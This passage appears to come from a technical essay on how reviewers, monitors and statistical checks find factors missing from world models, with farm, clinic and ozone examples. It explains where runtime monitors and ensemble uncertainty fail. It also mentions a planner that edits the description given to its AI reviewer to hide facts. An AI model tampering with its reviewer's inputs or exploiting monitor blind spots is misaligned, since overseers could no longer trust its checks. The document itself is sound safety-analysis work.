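Other methods rely less on a diagram. In a premortem, a technique popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, team members imagine that their plan has gone ahead and failed badly. Each person works alone to write down reasons for the failure, and the team then pools them. The reasons come from the team's own knowledge, including doubts that people might not raise while everyone is defending the plan. Reviewers of a world model could imagine that the verifier approved a plan that caused a disaster, even though every equation in the model was correct. They would then have to look for the cause outside the model.

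Reviewers can also compare the model with a second model of the same situation, built by a different team that hasn't seen the first. They treat every variable, agent or causal channel that appears in only one of the two as a candidate. For example, a hydrologist's model of a valley might include wells that an agronomist's model omits. The comparison can't expose anything that both teams leave out, so it works best if they differ in their training, data and starting assumptions. It is less effective if both teams are given the same description of the problem.

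Reviewers can also ask the people a plan would affect, who may know little about the model but know what they depend on. Someone who sleeps on the floor, for instance, could have warned the makers of the robot vacuum cleaner about hair. Deciding whom to ask is the hard part, because a list of affected people drawn from the model will omit anyone the model leaves out.

A red team, a group that tries to defeat a system's safeguards, could search for omissions in return for a reward. Its members would look for a missing factor that would make the verifier reject a plan it had approved. They would add the factor to a copy of the model and run the verifier again. If the plan failed, a judge would decide whether the factor was realistic, and the team would get the reward only if it was. Without the judge, the team could earn the reward by inventing a disaster. The team's suggestions would still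 be limited by what its members know, but the reward would give them a reason to look further and to ignore trivial omissions.

### Two searches on the farm

A HAZOP of the farm's pump could start with the flow of water.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible causes and consequences |
|---|---|---|
| None | No water reaches the crops | Power cut; dry borehole; lost harvest |
| Less | Too little water | Worn pump; falling water table |
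| More | Too much water | Waterlogged fields; falling water table |
| Reverse | Water runs back down the borehole | Fertiliser in the groundwater |

All four rows can lead the team to groundwater, which the farm's model lacks, but none lists the village's wells directly. The team will find the wells if it goes on to consider who else uses the groundwater, but it may stop at the falling water table if it studies only the farm's own land.

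Another reason HAZOP can miss the wells is that its guide words describe departures from what the designers intend. If the planner intends to pump at 10, the village suffers damage of 108 without any deviation. The guide word "more" covers this plan only if the team measures deviations from the past rate of 4.

Consultation is more likely to identify the wells, provided the farm asks the right people. Its workers and customers may not mention them. But if the farm uses a geological map to find everyone living above the aquifer, and asks each household what it relies on that the pump could affect, the villagers will probably mention their wells. This would find the missing variable, but someone else would have to work out the size of the effect, since the farm's pumping has never harmed a well and the villagers may not know how much damage to expect.

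### How much hazard analysis finds

In a European project that ran from 1998 to 2001, seven teams separately analysed the same ammonia storage plant. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) compared the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. Some teams worked down from possible accidents to their causes, some used HAZOP or similar methods to work up from individual failures, and others used checklists of places where ammonia could escape. The teams' selected accident scenarios differed substantially in detail, but every team found the most important hazardous events.

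This is encouraging for a familiar kind of plant. But all the teams worked from the same documents, shared assumptions and answers from the plant's staff, so they could all have missed a hazard that these left out. The teams also agreed less on the causes of accidents than on the accidents themselves. Their models had very different sets of initiating events, which overlapped only partly. For one accident, a break in the connection between a ship and its unloading arm, estimates ranged from 4.1 in a million to 5.8 in a thousand per year, a factor of about 1,400. Differences in data, methods and what the teams included all contributed to this range.

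Agreement was weaker in a British clinic for people taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues formed two groups of five staff with matching professions. One group spent two hours on the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which a leader prompts a team with "what if" questions. The other spent six hours on a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team considers how each step of a process could fail.

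The SWIFT group found 61 risks and the FMEA group 72. Only 17 of the SWIFT group's risks fully matched risks on the FMEA list, and another 11 matched in part. The FMEA group gave 12 risks its highest rating, and seven of these had no match at all on the SWIFT list. The difference in time may partly explain these mismatches. Nine of the ten participants nevertheless thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

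The risks that both groups missed are more worrying. Both used the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, which covered only what the clinic controlled. Earlier investigations and interviews had strongly indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, but communication with other services was largely absent from both lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic took blood samples. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but left the issue off the final list because it didn't fit the diagram. Potts and colleagues recommend recording such issues and regularly reconsidering the boundary of the analysis. Comparing two lists can help to estimate how many risks both missed, but only under assumptions that a shared diagram may violate.

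A list of possible failures can also be compared with incident records. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two hospital teams that had applied FMEA to the use of two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant incidents reported over three years, 13 were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine involved doses that patients had not received, the most frequently reported problem. Applying the guide word "none" to the step of giving a dose would have suggested this failure. FMEA has no fixed guide words, so the teams had to think of each failure themselves.

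In the same study, Shebl and colleagues sent the results to 56 professionals whom they had originally invited to join the teams. Only three replied, despite weekly reminders for three weeks. One of them pointed out that the teams had overlooked checks for allergies and records of patients' weight and age. A consultation may draw few replies, and a lack of replies is not evidence that the list is complete.

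*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a frequently cited success of STPA, a pilot at Google. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service, and Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This suggests that STPA can find important problems with modest effort. But Google ran the pilot itself and made this judgement in hindsight, and the result does not show how many defects the engineers missed.

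Most experiments on premortems have not measured coverage. In *Back to the Future*, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) asked people to explain events that were either certain or merely possible. People gave fuller explanations when the event was certain, but whether it was in the past or the future made little difference. Klein later credited this "prospective hindsight" with a 30% improvement in correctly identifying reasons for outcomes. However, the events were hypothetical, so the experiment could not establish which reasons were correct. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic and found that a premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than other forms of critique did. Lower confidence doesn't show that people found a plan's hidden flaws, though it may be appropriate when the plan has them.

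Thinking of further causes can also improve people's judgement of how much is missing. Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) tested hospitality managers on a fault tree for restaurant failure. Like the students and mechanics in earlier experiments, the managers underestimated the causes that the tree left out, but adding their own causes to the tree reduced this bias. It is therefore better to ask reviewers to suggest missing factors before asking them whether the model seems complete. Asking inexperienced reviewers for a long list may backfire, though, because the difficulty of producing one can make them underestimate what remains.

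### Language models as a source of candidates

Language models can quickly suggest possible missing factors, and their training text covers more kinds of failure than any team of experts has read about. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, suggest that AI agents should routinely consider what could follow from all their proposed actions together, and what would happen if one of them failed. Reviewers could compare the answers with the world model. In causal analysis, *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) similarly uses language models to supply hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that affect both a treatment and its outcome.

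False suggestions are common when models do a whole hazard analysis alone. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models a diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments. All four produced worksheets that scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even if 37% of those were valid, each worksheet would contain only about 13 valid scenarios.

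Similarity to an expert's worksheet is thus a poor measure of whether the scenarios make sense. It is also a poor measure of success at finding omissions, since including a hazard that the expert overlooked would lower the score. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026), which generates scenarios from reports that aviation staff submit voluntarily, has the same problem. It measures realism by comparing its scenarios with past events, and notes that a plausible new event may score badly. The reports also overrepresent hazards that people noticed and survived. A better test is to have experts on the system review the output for coverage and accuracy, as Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) did in *AI-assisted HAZOP* for a portable water production system.

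Results with STPA are mixed. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to analyse automatic emergency braking and electricity demand management. They found it too unreliable to use without human intervention, but concluded that it might outperform human experts if people designed the process carefully. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) found weaknesses in the analyses that ChatGPT and Gemini produced alone, although ChatGPT's were generally more comprehensive.

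Part of the problem may be how people use the models. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS notes that a simple request to list hazards often produces output that engineers can't easily trace to its inputs or review systematically. It proposes giving the model a restricted role in a workflow that engineers lead, with checkpoints and a standard format. Today's models are also much stronger than the GPT-4o generation that Lee and colleagues tested, so the share of valid scenarios may now be considerably higher. Even a list with many false suggestions can be useful if reviewers have time to check them all.

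### Blind spots and long lists

One objection to all these methods is that a checklist omits whatever its authors overlooked. HAZOP's guide words work well for flows and pressures, but they are less likely to bring to mind a lawsuit or a change in how people drive. Checklists can also narrow the thinking of the people who use them, so the UK Ministry of Defence advises SWIFT leaders to use theirs only for prompting and not to share them with the experts who are brainstorming. The ministry's sample checklist includes floods, fog, vandalism and sabotage. It considers human factors too broad for a specific checklist to be written in advance, and recommends analysing the particular situation first.

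Combining methods helps if they miss different things. At the warfarin clinic, each group found many risks that the other missed, but because both worked from the same diagram, both missed some of the most serious ones. A second method therefore adds less if it is limited to the same boundary as the first. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly warn that engineers working on AI may consider only the algorithm and leave out the people and organisations around it. At least one source of candidate factors should not be limited to the boundary that the model's authors chose.

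AI reviewers may share the blind spots of the AI that built the model. If one language model writes the farm's world model and then proposes additions to it, it may omit the village again for the same reason. Asking the same model repeatedly can help very little. Chen and colleagues pooled ten lists from one model and still lacked much of the correct answer. Bellay and colleagues warn that an agent that keeps reading prompts it wrote may drift into a biased perspective.

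Changing the procedure can help somewhat even when the model stays the same. In the clinical study, the pipeline and the single prompt used the same judge model but caught different omissions. The single prompt flagged at least one flawed note in 77 of 112 consultations, and the two methods together did so in 84. Using a different model might add more, but models trained on similar text may miss some of the same factors. Maps, incident records and replies from villagers are more independent because their contents don't depend on a language model's output.

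An AI reviewer can also fail for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that themselves perform hazard analyses. The hazards it identifies include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report that is released with unresolved errors. For example, a planner that can edit the description given to a reviewer could remove the facts that would have suggested a missing factor.

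The remaining objection is that long lists of trivial candidates wear reviewers out. In the clinical study, a simple version of the method checked about 62 unfiltered facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, because good notes leave out many minor details. When Fox and colleagues extended the pipeline's rule from critical facts to those of medium severity, it caught 59.0% of the omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the complete notes. On real notes from commercial AI scribes, the original rule's false-alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 22.4%.

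A world model, unlike a clinical note, lets reviewers filter candidates by adding a rough version of each to the model and keeping it only if the verdict on some plan changes. This removes most trivial candidates automatically, but which ones remain depends on how large an effect the reviewers assume. Suppose they add the village's wells to the farm's model with damage of c(u − 4)² above a rate of 4, without knowing that c is really 3. At a rate of 10, the model predicts a result of 50 − 36c. Past practice gave 32, so the plan looks worse only if c is greater than 0.5. Reviewers who guess 0.1 would predict 46.4 and might dismiss the wells as trivial. If they instead test the largest value they consider plausible, they will keep the wells as long as that value is above 0.5, even if it is far from 3.

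## What observation and trial operation can reveal

Reviewers can search for missing factors before anyone carries out a plan, because the search needs no data on the model's performance. Once the farm starts pumping, its measurements may reveal factors that nobody thought of. If a factor disturbs a variable the model tracks, it leaves a residual, the difference between the predicted and observed values. Comparing predictions with data will never reveal a factor that affects only things the model does not track, because the predictions will still be correct.

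### Salt in the farm's water

The damage to the village's wells does not show up as a prediction error, because the farm gets exactly the benefit its model predicts. Further seasons would only strengthen people's confidence in the model.

Suppose pumping at 5 also draws salt into the farm's own water. The model predicts a benefit of 50 − 12.5 = 37.5, but the farm gets 37.0 on average. If the benefit varies randomly from season to season with a standard deviation of 0.5, one harvest is too few to detect the difference. The average over n seasons has a standard error of 0.5/√n, so after nine seasons the shift of 0.5 equals three standard errors, and a shortfall that large is unlikely to be chance. But the observed average also varies, so the farm has only an even chance of seeing a shortfall of at least 0.5 by then. Over the same nine seasons the village loses 3 each season, or 27 in total,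 and none of that loss appears in the farm's data, which show only the effect of the salt.

The damage to the wells appears only above a rate of 4. If the same is true of the salt, the farm's past records contain no trace of either.

A residual alone does not show whether the shortfall comes from salt, a worn pump or a wrong number in the benefit formula. Changing the formula from 10u − u²/2 to 9.9u − u²/2 would remove the residual, since the new formula gives exactly 37.0 at a rate of 5. But it gives 31.6 at a rate of 4, where the farm has averaged 32, so it would not fit the old records. If the farm had only ever pumped at 5, the false correction would fit all the records and hide the omission.

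### Patterns in the residuals

Residuals can average zero even when a model omits something important. The predictions of the braking model trained without a variable for ice are right on average but 9.8 metres too short on icy days. A reviewer who looks at individual residuals will see that the ones from those days are far from the rest and can ask what was different. Plotting residuals against time, place and each recorded variable can reveal other patterns. On the farm, a shortfall that grew every season would suggest that something was accumulating.

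A more formal check is whether past observations improve a prediction that already uses the present ones. If they do, a state variable is probably missing, because the past adds nothing when the recorded state contains everything that matters for what happens next (the Markov property). For example, one photograph of a swinging pendulum doesn't show which way it is moving, but two photographs taken in quick succession do.

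Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, turns this idea into a score. An algorithm first predicts the next observation as well as it can from the current observation and action. Two linear models then try to predict the errors that remain, one from the current data alone and the other from the two previous steps as well. If their mean squared errors on new data are E₁ and E₂, the score is

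(E₁ − E₂) / E₁,

with negative values counted as 0.

Mysore tried this on CartPole, a simulated task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With positions and velocities both recorded, the score was 0.00. Hiding the velocities raised it to 0.42 and cut the agent's reward from 500 to 43. An agent that also received the two previous observations earned 500 again. But the score depended on how the agent behaved. When an untrained agent moved the cart at random, hiding the velocities produced a score of only 0.002.

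The check was less reliable when Mysore added sensor noise that partly carried over from one step to the next. Among 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm, the score rose with the amount of carry-over in seven but fell in eight. In the simpler tasks, the first algorithm was flexible enough to learn the noise pattern, leaving nothing for the linear models to detect. A low score is therefore weak evidence that no variable is missing. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) offers a test with stronger statistical guarantees, though Mysore notes that it gives a yes-or-no answer without measuring severity.

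Checking whether past outcomes improve the model's predictions also misses some omitted factors. If ice forms independently each day, yesterday's braking distance gives no information about today's. This check would also miss the salt in the farm's water if the loss depended only on the current pumping rate, though the average residual would eventually reveal it.

### Hidden common causes

A model that omits a common cause of two things can be accurate until a planner uses it. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) gives the example of students who spend little time on problem sets and tend to get the highest grades. Aptitude could explain both. A model without aptitude can predict grades from study time as long as students choose their own hours, but a planner that used the model to raise grades would recommend that struggling students study less.

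More records of the same kind would not correct the model. Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, consider the best predictor that anyone could learn from records in which a hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. In a linear model, once an agent sets the action itself, the predictor's expected squared error is at least

γ²‖Vμ‖².

Here γ is the strength of the hidden factor's effect, V describes how the factor enters the outcome, and μ is the shift in the factor's expected value when the agent sets the action instead of observing it. The formula does not include the number of records.

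One sign of a hidden common cause is that two recorded quantities remain correlated after a reviewer has allowed for every link between them in the model. The correlation can also come from a missing direct link, which is another omission. Another sign of a hidden common cause is that residuals were small on the recorded data but grow once the planner starts choosing the actions. Lange and Kording note that settling such questions takes expert knowledge or a different kind of data, such as the results of interventions.

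### Small trials

In a deliberate intervention, people change one thing and observe what follows. Song and Cai calculate how many trials this takes for a system with E real causal links. Suppose each trial of a link has at least a probability q of making the intended change and a probability r of detecting the response. If the trials are independent, the chance of missing any link is at most δ when each link gets at least

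ln(E/δ) / (qr)

trials. With 20 links, a δ of 5%, and q and r both equal to one half, that is about 24 trials per link. If r is zero, no number of trials is enough. This is the farm's situation with the village, because it has no gauge in the wells. The theorem also assumes that someone has listed the things at both ends of each link. It limits missed links but not false ones, since Song and Cai's rule accepts a link after a single matching response.

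Small trials limit the harm but also weaken the signal. Suppose the village lets the farm install a gauge that measures the damage with a random error of 0.5 per season.

| Pumping rate | Damage per season | Seasons needed for three standard errors | Total damage by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 0.03 | 2,500 | 75 |
| 4.5 | 0.75 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The most cautious trial would take 2,500 seasons and do the most damage in total. A trial at a pumping rate of 5 gives a clear answer after one season, but people could still misread it by assuming that each further unit of pumping adds another 3 to the damage. They would then predict damage of 18 at a rate of 10, when the true figure is 108.

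### What a runtime monitor can detect

A runtime monitor checks measurements while a system operates and halts the planner when they depart from what the model allows. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, derive monitors from the same model that people used for the safety proof:

1. Before operation, a proof establishes that every course of events the model allows is safe.
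2. A second proof turns the model into a condition on successive measurements, which holds if the model could have led from one to the next.
3. During operation, the monitor evaluates this condition after each measurement.
4. If the condition holds, the safety proof still applies. If it fails, a fallback controller takes over.

If a model specifies that x grows at the rate x² + x, a measurement of 2 followed by 3 fits the model, but 2 followed by 1 does not. A monitor that compares measurements with the model must give a warning before harm occurs. If a car must stay at least a foot away from other cars, an alarm at one foot may come too late to prevent a collision, so the monitor checks the stopping distance.

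Monitors must tolerate some noise, and that tolerance can hide small residuals. Suppose the farm's monitor lets each season's benefit differ from the prediction by up to 1.5, or three standard deviations. At a rate of 5, the salt would trigger the monitor in only about one season in 44, so a monitor that also tracked the average over several seasons would work better. A sound overapproximation also makes alarms rarer, because the model allows a wider range of outcomes. This is acceptable for the variables the model tracks, since the safety proof covers the whole range.

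A monitor cannot detect an effect that never reaches its measurements, whatever its tolerance setting. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) illustrate this with an observer who can see two signals, p and r, but not an error, e. In one system, r appears two steps after every error, so the observer always finds out. In another, r eventually appears after every error, but the delay can be arbitrarily long. In a third, the observer sees an endless series of p whether or not an error has occurred, so can never tell if one has. Likewise, the farm's monitor gives no information about the village, because pumping at 10 produces the same readings whether or not the village has wells.

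Engineers can use Bollig's method to work out in advance whether a monitor could detect a given error, but the method requires a model of the system that includes the error. It can therefore reveal gaps in sensor coverage only for hazards that someone has already thought of.

### Whether a model's uncertainty gives warning

Some planners treat a world model's uncertainty as a warning. A common way to measure this uncertainty is to train an ensemble of networks on the same data, each starting from different random values, and see how much their predictions disagree. If all the networks lack a variable, their disagreement cannot represent uncertainty about it. Disagreement can also fail to warn about something the model does represent.

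Kwon, Delavari and colleagues demonstrated this in CARLA, a driving simulator, in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026). They trained a world model on 96,000 frames of expert driving. While the car drives, the model updates its internal state with each new camera image. When it plans, it has no future images, so it predicts each state from the one before, up to 15 steps ahead. The planner searches these predicted futures with a variant of the cross-entropy method.

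Kwon and colleagues then tested whether obstacles remained detectable in the imagined futures. They trained a small network to recognise an obstacle from the model's internal state and applied it to 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without. They also tested whether disagreement among five networks that predict the next state could separate the two groups. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen sequence with an obstacle scores higher than a randomly chosen one without, so guessing gives 0.50.

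| Internal state | Obstacle detector | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Updated with the camera image | 0.85 | – |
| Imagined, 1 step ahead | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Imagined, 15 steps ahead | 0.71 | 0.51 |

The obstacles gradually faded from the predicted futures, and the five networks' predictions agreed as this happened. When given the obstacles' coordinates directly, the system avoided all 28 obstacles in its test drives. Without the coordinates and the mechanisms that used them, it avoided none of the nine obstacles on one route.

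This case study tested one trained model on three fixed routes with stationary obstacles. The detector had learned from states updated with camera images, so some of its decline may be due to unfamiliar input rather than lost information. But a constant mismatch would not explain why the detector got worse with each step. The five networks were parts of a single world model, which may have made them more likely to agree.

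Training the members of an ensemble separately reduces overconfidence but does not eliminate it. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of a robot's world model, separate training roughly halved the overconfidence, but 100 steps ahead, a range that should have contained the true outcome 68% of the time still contained it only 15% of the time.

Disagreement is a better indicator of prediction error close to the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.678 between the two in situations typical of the task, but only 0.027 when the actions were random. A planner that searches widely is likely to consider actions for which disagreement is a weak indicator of error.

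*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) explains why disagreement within an ensemble can fail to reflect how much is unknown. Under the paper's assumptions, long training can reduce disagreement to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same. Where the data do not determine the prediction, disagreement depends on the random starting values. Both can happen in the farm's model if it includes the damage term c(u − 4)², since the past records contain no information about c. If training favours simple models, every member of the ensemble sets c to 0 and predicts no damage at a rate of 10. Otherwise, each member keeps its starting value of c, and their predictions differ by 36 times the differences in those values. This disagreement would warn people, but its size would depend on a setting that someone chose before training.

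Larger models may have less of this hidden uncertainty. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) separates uncertainty that appears as disagreement from uncertainty that stays hidden. Disagreement falls by roughly 17% to 37% with each tenfold increase in model size, and hidden uncertainty falls faster. But someone who sees only the disagreement still can't tell how much hidden uncertainty is left.

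### Revising a model after a surprise

When a model cannot explain an outcome, someone has to revise the model. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies an agent who divides her belief among several causal models and takes the action that looks best. After each outcome, she rules out the models that could not have produced it and gives more weight to those that made it likely. If none of her models could have produced it, the outcome is inexplicable, and she adopts a different set of beliefs. The theory specifies these replacement beliefs in advance, but she does not need to have considered them.

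In an example from Halpern and colleagues, a colonial governor offers a bounty for dead cobras. His model predicts that the snake population will fall from 1 to 0, on a scale from 0 to 2, but it omits the possibility that people will breed snakes to collect the bounty. Some of these snakes escape, and the population rises to 2. The governor's model cannot explain the rise, so he adopts the correct model and withdraws the bounty. He discovers the omission because breeding affects the snake population, which he tracks. The example makes revision look easy because they supply the correct model as his replacement beliefs and do not explain how he would come to think of breeding.

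In another example, a tribe performs a ritual every morning because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, as they predict. They could discover their mistake by skipping the ritual, but according to their model that would be a disaster. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the action that looks best produces only observations that leave the agent's beliefs unchanged. The tribe's mistake is an error of commission, but the farm can get stuck in the same way because pumping at 10 keeps producing the predicted benefit.

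The third example never reaches a steady state. An agent repeatedly chooses right or left, and each choice either succeeds or fails. The agent considers two models, and both are wrong.

| | Success rate for right | Success rate for left |
|---|---|---|
| Model R | 75% | 50% |
| Model L | 50% | 75% |
| Truth | 50% | 50% |

Suppose she starts by believing model R and chooses right. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of R by 0.75/0.50 = 1.5, and each failure by 0.25/0.50 = 0.5. She succeeds about half the time, and one success and one failure together multiply the odds by 0.75. Her belief therefore moves towards model L until she switches to left, where the same process eventually moves it back towards R. She keeps switching forever. Either model could produce any single outcome, so she never sees one she can't explain and never considers a third model.

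The switching does her no harm here, because both choices are equally good. But the example shows that an agent can keep updating on good data without discovering that all its models are wrong. Her updating compares the two models with each other but does not test whether either one fits the data. A simple tally would expose the problem, since each model predicts a 75% success rate for one of the choices and she succeeds only half the time with either.

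Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent who suspects that her models are incomplete. She estimates how likely each action is to produce an outcome her models can't explain, and she assigns a value to finding one. This gives her a reason to experiment when her known options are poor, even though she can't predict what she will find.

### The Antarctic ozone hole

Measurements in Antarctica revealed that models of the ozone layer left out a set of chemical reactions. By the early 1980s, scientists knew that chlorofluorocarbons, a family of industrial gases, release chlorine that destroys ozone. They predicted a loss of a few percent that might become observable in the twenty-first century (Solomon, 1999, *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*). In May 1985, Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a far larger loss over their station at Halley Bay. October ozone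 there was about 30% lower in 1980–84 than in 1957–73, according to Solomon, Garcia and colleagues (1986), in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*.

The models included reactions between gases but omitted reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone, normally hold much of the chlorine. Solomon and colleagues proposed that these two compounds react with each other on polar stratospheric clouds, which form in extreme cold, and that this greatly speeds up ozone loss. Scientists already knew about the compounds and the clouds, but the models lacked the causal link between them. The explorer Robert Falcon Scott had described an iridescent cloud in Antarctica in 1911, and satellite observations of such clouds appeared in 1982.

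Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, explained in a letter to Pukelsheim that the team's computer program flagged satellite readings below 180 Dobson units, a measure of the total ozone overhead, but did not delete them. The limit seemed reasonable because nobody had reported a reliable value that low before 1983. Pukelsheim was trying to trace a popular story that NASA's satellite recorded the hole first but the program threw the low readings away, and describes the search in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990).

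In mid-1984, NASA's team processed the data from October 1983 and noticed a sudden increase in flagged readings. The team checked them against a ground station at the South Pole, which had reported a normal 300 units. The station's figure was wrong because its operators had used the wrong wavelengths. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) adds that new data from the station confirmed the satellite's readings in October 1984. In December, the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference, five months before the British paper appeared. The British team had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm its low readings, but the letter went to a centre that did not handle the satellite data.

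Much of this account comes from the NASA scientists involved. *What did NASA know?* (Gavin, 2017) includes a copy of the conference summary, which supports their claim that they found the low values independently. Farman later recalled that nobody at NASA had been looking at the flagged data, but he also thought NASA knew of the problem before his paper came out.

The popular story is partly right, because NASA's software was not designed for such low values. It estimated ozone using 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units, and it could not reliably process values far outside that range. The measurements therefore also depended on a model that left out what was happening over Antarctica.

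The low readings did not show what caused the ozone loss. Some scientists proposed that high solar activity had produced extra nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone. Others proposed that rising air had carried ozone-poor air up from below. Further measurements contradicted both ideas by showing that nitrogen oxides over Antarctica were unusually low and that the air was sinking.

Scientists might have found the missing reactions sooner by investigating an earlier residual. In the late 1970s, measurements showed a steep drop in nitrogen dioxide towards the poles that nobody could explain. The chemistry behind this "cliff" turned out to be closely linked to that of the ozone hole. Solomon suggests that if scientists had understood the cliff better in the early 1980s, they might have predicted the hole before anyone observed it.

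## Estimating what a review has missed and what a guarantee is then worth

Monitoring detects only the omissions that affect something it measures, and a search for missing factors can stop while many remain. Reviewers can't certify a model as complete by reading it, but they can use how much their findings overlap to estimate how many omissions they have missed. People can then allow for possible omissions when deciding how much to rely on a proof based on the model.

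### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Since the early 1990s, software engineers have used this method, capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected the same design or code.

Suppose two people separately review a model of the farm's whole valley. One finds 12 omissions and the other finds 10, and 6 omissions appear on both lists. The first reviewer therefore found 6 of the second reviewer's 10, or 60%. If those 10 are a fair sample of all the omissions, the first reviewer found about 60% of the total, which must then be about 12/0.6 = 20. In general, the estimated total is

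N = n₁ × n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of omissions on both. Here N = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The reviewers know of 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 omissions, so about 4 remain.

With lists this short, the estimate is imprecise. If the reviewers had 5 omissions in common instead of 6, the estimated number that both missed would be about 7, and if they had 7 in common, it would be about 2. If they had none in common, the formula would give no estimate.

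The method also depends on several assumptions:

- The model does not change between the reviews.
- Every entry is a real omission, and someone can tell when two entries describe the same one.
- The reviewers work independently, so one reviewer's finding an omission doesn't make the other more or less likely to find it.
- All omissions are about equally easy to find.

Deciding whether two entries match is harder than recognising a marked fish. The two groups that analysed the warfarin clinic listed 61 and 72 risks. Counting only the 17 full matches gives an estimated total of 258 risks, with 142 missing from both lists. Counting the 11 partial matches as well lowers the estimated total to 157, with 52 missing. False entries, such as unnecessary additions proposed by an AI reviewer, make the estimate too high because they lengthen a list without adding many matches.

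### Shared blind spots

The estimate is too low when reviewers overlook the same things. Suppose the valley model also lacks 30 factors that neither reviewer could have thought of. Their lists would still contain 12 and 10 omissions, with 6 in common, so the estimate would still be 20, but the true total would be 50.

A milder difference in difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose a model has 10 obvious omissions and 30 obscure ones, and a reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each obvious omission and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each reviewer finds 9 obvious and 3 obscure omissions, or 12 in all. Two reviewers' lists have about 8.4 omissions in common, nearly all of them obvious, so the estimated total is 12 × 12 / 8.4, or about 17. The reviewers would conclude that one or two omissions remain to be found, when about 24 do.

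Dividing the work between reviewers causes the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If one reviewer studies only the water and the other only the electricity supply, their lists will barely overlap even if both are thorough. At the warfarin clinic, the groups' different methods would have raised the estimate and their shared diagram would have lowered it, so nobody can tell whether it was too high or too low.

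With three or more lists, statisticians can detect and correct for some of this dependence. But adding lists does not reveal an omission that no reviewer can find. Ten copies of one language model may agree closely and produce a low estimate of what they missed because they all lack the same knowledge.

Another way to measure a review is to remove known items from a copy of the model and see how many the reviewers miss. If they notice 7 of 10 removed variables and also report 14 real omissions, the estimated total of real omissions is 14/0.7 = 20. This method doesn't require comparing reviewers with each other, but they may find the removed variables, which the model's authors had thought of, more easily than factors that nobody involved had considered.

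### The chance that the next finding is new

When findings arrive one at a time, reviewers can use a formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding will be new is

f₁ / n,

where n is the number of findings so far and f₁ is the number of items that have come up exactly once. Suppose reviewers ask a language model 100 times to name one missing factor, and 8 factors come up only once. The chance that the next answer names a new factor is then about 8%.

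This works because we can compare each of the 100 answers with the other 99. An answer is missing from the other 99 only if it came up exactly once. Eight answers did, so 8 in 100 would have been new.

The formula doesn't suit the two reviewers of the valley model, because neither would list the same omission twice. Of the 22 entries in their combined lists, 10 appear only once, so the formula gives 45%. But if the two reviewers missed 4 of 20 equally obvious omissions, only about 20% of a third reviewer's findings would be new.

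Software testers use the estimate with fuzzers, tools that run a program on huge numbers of random inputs. If 5 behaviours have each appeared exactly once in a million inputs, the next input has about a 5 in a million chance of producing a behaviour not seen before. Testers can use this to decide when further testing is no longer worthwhile.

A low estimate means that the current search is nearly exhausted, which can happen even when the model under review is far from complete. If a language model keeps repeating the same few suggestions, the estimate will soon be close to zero. The estimate also assumes that the next input comes from the same source as the earlier ones. An attacker who chooses inputs deliberately, or a planner that searches for unusual actions, may find a new behaviour much sooner than a random test would.

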